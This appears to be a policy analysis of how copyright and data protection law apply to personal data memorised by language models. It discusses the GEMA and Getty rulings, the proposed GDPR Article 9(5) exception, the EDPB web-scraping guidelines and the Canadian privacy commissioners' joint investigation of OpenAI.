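In November 2025 a Munich court ruled for GEMA, a German music rights society, in its case against OpenAI over the lyrics of nine songs. Simple prompts had produced the lyrics largely unchanged. The court held that the model had memorized them, and that this was a reproduction under copyright law even though the weights encoded the words as probabilities. It also held OpenAI responsible for the outputs, rejecting the company's argument that the users who wrote the prompts were. The first-instance judgment was open to appeal.

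A week earlier, the High Court in London had reached a seemingly opposite result. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, argued that Stability AI's image generator was an "infringing copy" of its photographs. The judge disagreed because the model did not store or reproduce the photographs. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. The Munich court had evidence that the model reproduced particular lyrics, while Getty did not argue that the weights contained copies of its photographs. Memorization varies from one work to another, so a model can contain a copy of a particular song but no copy of a given photograph. This variation fits the Board's case-by-case approach better than a rule that weights always or never contain personal data.

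Neither ruling decides the privacy question. Copyright protects a particular expression, so a model that gave Hanne's diagnosis in new words might disclose her health information without infringing anyone's copyright.

### Avoid, remove or protect

Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing especially sensitive personal data, including information about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's highest court ruled that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and can't separate them, the prohibition covers the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. Applied literally, that ruling could make a collection of trillions of words of web text unlawful because it contains Hanne's diagnosis.

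In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a new exception for developing and operating AI. Its conditions, in a new Article 9(5), come in this order:

1. The developer takes measures to avoid collecting or otherwise processing sensitive data.
2. If it finds such data in its datasets or its model anyway, it removes the data.
3. If removal would take "disproportionate effort", it prevents the data "from being used to produce outputs" and from reaching third parties.

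Deleting a few sentences from a dataset is easy once someone has found them, but the only sure way to remove them from a finished model is to retrain it, which is expensive. A developer could therefore nearly always claim that removal from the model takes disproportionate effort, and the output filter would become the legal substitute for changing the weights.

This would rely on the filter where it is weakest. Article 9 treats Hanne's diagnosis as sensitive data, but not her phone number. Filters can recognise a phone number fairly well, but a model can reveal her epilepsy without naming it, by mentioning a drug, a clinic or the year she stopped driving.

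The third condition makes little sense for open-weight models, since people who download the weights can run them without the filter. Publishing a model that the developer knows to contain sensitive data might breach the condition, because the data would then be available to third parties. But the developer would have to find the data first, so it may avoid searching thoroughly. Regulators could counter this by requiring a proper search as part of the first step.

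Supporters of the exception can argue that nobody training on large amounts of web text can fully obey the current rule, so authorities must either overlook violations or stop the training altogether. A conditional exception would at least give authorities specific duties to enforce. It would also spare developers from rebuilding a whole model over a few stray sentences.

The privacy group noyb objects that the proposal favours one technology. A company that couldn't lawfully keep Hanne's diagnosis in an ordinary database might be able to keep it in a model, which is harder to inspect and correct. EDRi, a network of digital rights organisations, sees the Commission's wider package as a major rollback of digital protections.

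EU governments agreed on a joint position on the data protection and privacy rules on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The rules can't become law until the Council and the European Parliament agree on the same text. Parliament has yet to decide whether AI should have its own exception. If there is one, the Council and Parliament must also settle who decides whether removing personal data takes too much effort, and how well a filter must work to count as protection.

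### The draft rules on web scraping

The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*, adopted in July 2026, explain what existing law requires, and most of the work they describe comes before training. Developers should define what they want to collect, consider using synthetic data instead, and exclude websites that typically contain unwanted kinds of personal data or that clearly oppose scraping. After collection, they should filter the text and, where feasible, anonymise it or replace real details with synthetic ones.

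Hanne's forum is an obvious one to exclude under these rules, since patients' forums consist largely of health data. The four other websites are harder to exclude because they may cover many subjects. The Board recommends filters based on the form of the text, which could find her phone number but would probably miss her diagnosis.

For sensitive data that gets through, the EDPB suggests borrowing from *GC and Others*, a 2019 judgment about search engines. A search engine can't check every page in advance, so the court required it to act within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can cover sensitive data that a developer collects only incidentally, provided the developer has taken measures against both collecting and spreading it. The law firm Reed Smith concludes in *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI* that developers need safeguards before,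 during and after training. The draft therefore already resembles Article 9(5), though an authority would have to decide in each case whether the court's reasoning applies.

The guidelines also help determine whom Hanne can hold responsible. If a developer hires another company to scrape the web on its instructions, the developer is generally the controller. If it downloads a dataset that somebody else has already scraped, each party is responsible for its own processing, so the dataset's maker can't be blamed for the developer's decision to train on her post. The guidelines don't cover organisations that scrape and supply data without training models, so the duties of archives and dataset curators are less clear.

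Developers normally have to inform people when they collect data about them from other sources. The Board accepts that informing each person may be impossible or take disproportionate effort when data is scraped, but says developers shouldn't routinely rely on this exception. When they do rely on it, many people would never learn that their data had been collected, so they wouldn't know to object.

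Privacy World's *Regulating the irreversible* (2026) credits the Board with admitting that developers may not know what data they have collected and can't easily make a model unlearn it, but argues that the requirements don't always reflect this. The criticism is fair for any duty to erase data from finished weights. It is less persuasive for duties that apply before training, because the difficulty of removing data later is a good reason to be stricter about collecting it. The law firm Baker McKenzie expects the final version to differ from the draft only in small but possibly important ways.

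### Canada's investigation of OpenAI

No court has yet tested how all these duties apply to one developer. Italy's fine against OpenAI came closest, but a court annulled it on jurisdictional grounds. The most complete official examination so far is the *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC*, which the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada and its counterparts in Quebec, British Columbia and Alberta published on 6 May 2026 after three years of work.

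The investigation covered GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT at the time. The offices interviewed OpenAI's employees and tested the chatbot, but OpenAI refused them access to its systems. The table shows what the offices learned about each layer and what OpenAI has changed since.

| Layer | GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Later changes |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No masking of web text; forums, social media and children's sites included | A tool masks personal details in web text, licensed text and chats |
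| Training procedure | No differential privacy reported | None reported |
| Finished weights | OpenAI could not delete one person's data | OpenAI retired both models |
| Deployment filters | Refusals and name blocks covered only some kinds of personal data | Blocks on single details about public figures; web search for corrections |
| Accountability | No schedule for deleting raw web data; no accuracy tests for facts about people | Retention rules, accuracy tests and quarterly reports to the offices |

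More than 99% of the text used for the first stage of training came from the public web. The offices rejected OpenAI's description of the personal data in it as incidental. They found that the company had collected significant amounts of personal data, including medical information and information about children, to train its models, even if it hadn't been looking for particular people. They accepted that building a chatbot was a legitimate purpose but judged the collection too broad.

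OpenAI used another company's tool to filter users' chats before training on them. The tool removed certain identifiers but left opinions and personal characteristics, which could include details about a person's health. Until April 2024, users who opted out of training through their settings also lost their chat history. The offices considered the use of chats proportionate overall, but the federal, British Columbia and Alberta offices found that OpenAI should have obtained express consent.

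OpenAI reported that refusal training blocked private or sensitive information 98% of the time in GPT-3.5 and 100% of the time in GPT-4, but it gave the offices no evidence to support these figures. The figures also covered a much narrower range of information than Canadian law protects, and OpenAI had no measure of how often the models repeated opinions or rumours about people.

OpenAI also listed tokenization as a safeguard, arguing that the model never processes personal data in its original form. Tokenization offers hardly any protection, because the same software that turns Hanne's post into tokens can turn the tokens back into text.

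### What OpenAI changed

The offices first recommended that OpenAI stop collecting text from sources with a lot of personal data, such as forums and social media. They also asked it to "untrain" its models on data it had collected without consent, or show why this was impossible. OpenAI replied that each adjustment to the weights builds on all the earlier ones, so it can't isolate the effect of a single text. In the end, the federal office accepted masking before training and blocking afterwards.

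The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Overview of the Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew GPT-3.5 in July 2024 and GPT-4 in April 2025, and did not build its current models on them. Replacing a model removes the old weights from use more reliably than unlearning does. But OpenAI still keeps the raw web data, which can include pages that have since gone offline. Even if Hanne got all five copies of her post taken down, OpenAI might still have a copy.

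The new masking tool is the most important change. After fine-tuning it on a small part of the PII-Masking-300k benchmark, OpenAI reported a recall of 98% to 99% on that benchmark, with a false positive rate of 3% to 6%. In a second test on 80,000 invented chat excerpts, the tool largely agreed with human labels and did far better than the one it replaced.

These results are little evidence of how well the tool works on ordinary web pages. OpenAI's public Privacy Filter did equally well on that benchmark but usually worse on the other test sets that Uppala tried. The internal tool may be better than the public one, but the offices couldn't check this without access to OpenAI's systems. The report also includes no results by language or for names that detectors often miss.

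When someone asks for deletion, OpenAI adds verified details such as their name to a blocklist. Filters then check users' questions and the model's replies against it, and OpenAI leaves the details out of future training. It does this only if it can tie the information uniquely to the person asking, for instance through an e-mail address or phone number. Hanne could probably meet this condition because she put her number in the post. Someone with a common name whose illness a relative had described online might not be able to.

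OpenAI corrects false statements partly by prompting the model to search the web when someone asks about the person concerned. Web search seems to have stopped the false story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen, but it could make things worse for Hanne, since a search may find her post. In the offices' tests, GPT-4 with web search disclosed more personal data than GPT-3.5 without it when both were asked the same questions.

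### Why the Canadian offices disagreed

The federal office declared the complaint "conditionally resolved", while British Columbia and Alberta declared it unresolved. They had examined the same company and safeguards, but their laws define consent differently.

Federal law allows an organisation to rely on implied consent, depending on how sensitive the information is and what people reasonably expect. The federal office found that nobody could have expected their old posts to be used to train GPT-3.5. For newer models, it accepted that the public now knows more about AI training, and that masking and refusals greatly reduce the risk. It acknowledged that private individuals' data would probably remain in future training sets, but thought the amount might be small.

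In British Columbia, implied consent generally requires that the person voluntarily gave the organisation the information for a purpose that would have been obvious at the time. Alberta's rule is similar. Both provinces also allow consent by notice if people get a fair chance to refuse. Hanne gave her details to other patients on a forum, and OpenAI never notified her. The two offices concluded that OpenAI had not obtained valid consent for scraped data and could not do so.

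Quebec's office was conditionally satisfied with the purpose of the collection and with people's rights to access and delete their data, but not with consent. It wants OpenAI to check that websites told people their posts might be used to train AI. It also found that Quebec law requires training on chats to be off by default, whereas ChatGPT had it on.

Better technology can therefore resolve a complaint only where the law takes risk into account. Even if OpenAI's masking tool found every phone number and name, British Columbia's objection to collecting the posts would remain. A strict consent rule protects people who never agreed to the collection, but it may leave a developer with no lawful way to train on the open web. The federal approach can allow such models, but it relies on safeguards that the office could not test for itself.

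### Which layers regulators rely on

Regulators mostly ask developers to clean the data before training and to filter outputs afterwards. Ireland's Data Protection Commission obtained a similar combination of measures from Meta. The December 2026 commitment not to train on private messages collected through AI agents is stronger, because excluding a whole source doesn't depend on software recognising a name.

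None of these authorities has made differential privacy or unlearning a general requirement. The evidence supports this for unlearning, since the methods developers can afford often fail against a determined attacker. It is less clear for differential privacy, which would make a general chatbot considerably worse. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on patients' records could often accept the loss in quality, and regulators could reasonably expect it to explain why it had not used the method.

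The evidence also supports the preference for cleaning data first, because this is the main affordable protection that still works after the weights are copied or published. Output filters are a sensible second measure when a chatbot runs on the developer's own servers, but a regulator should not accept them as a substitute for cleaning the data if the developer plans to publish the weights.

Measurement is the weakest part of current supervision. Regulators have accepted masking largely based on developers' own tests. They could instead ask an independent laboratory to run each developer's tool on a secret sample of real, hand-labelled web pages and report the results separately for each language and type of personal detail. The laboratory could also count the people whom the tool missed on every page where they appeared, a number that cannot be worked out from an average recall of 98%.
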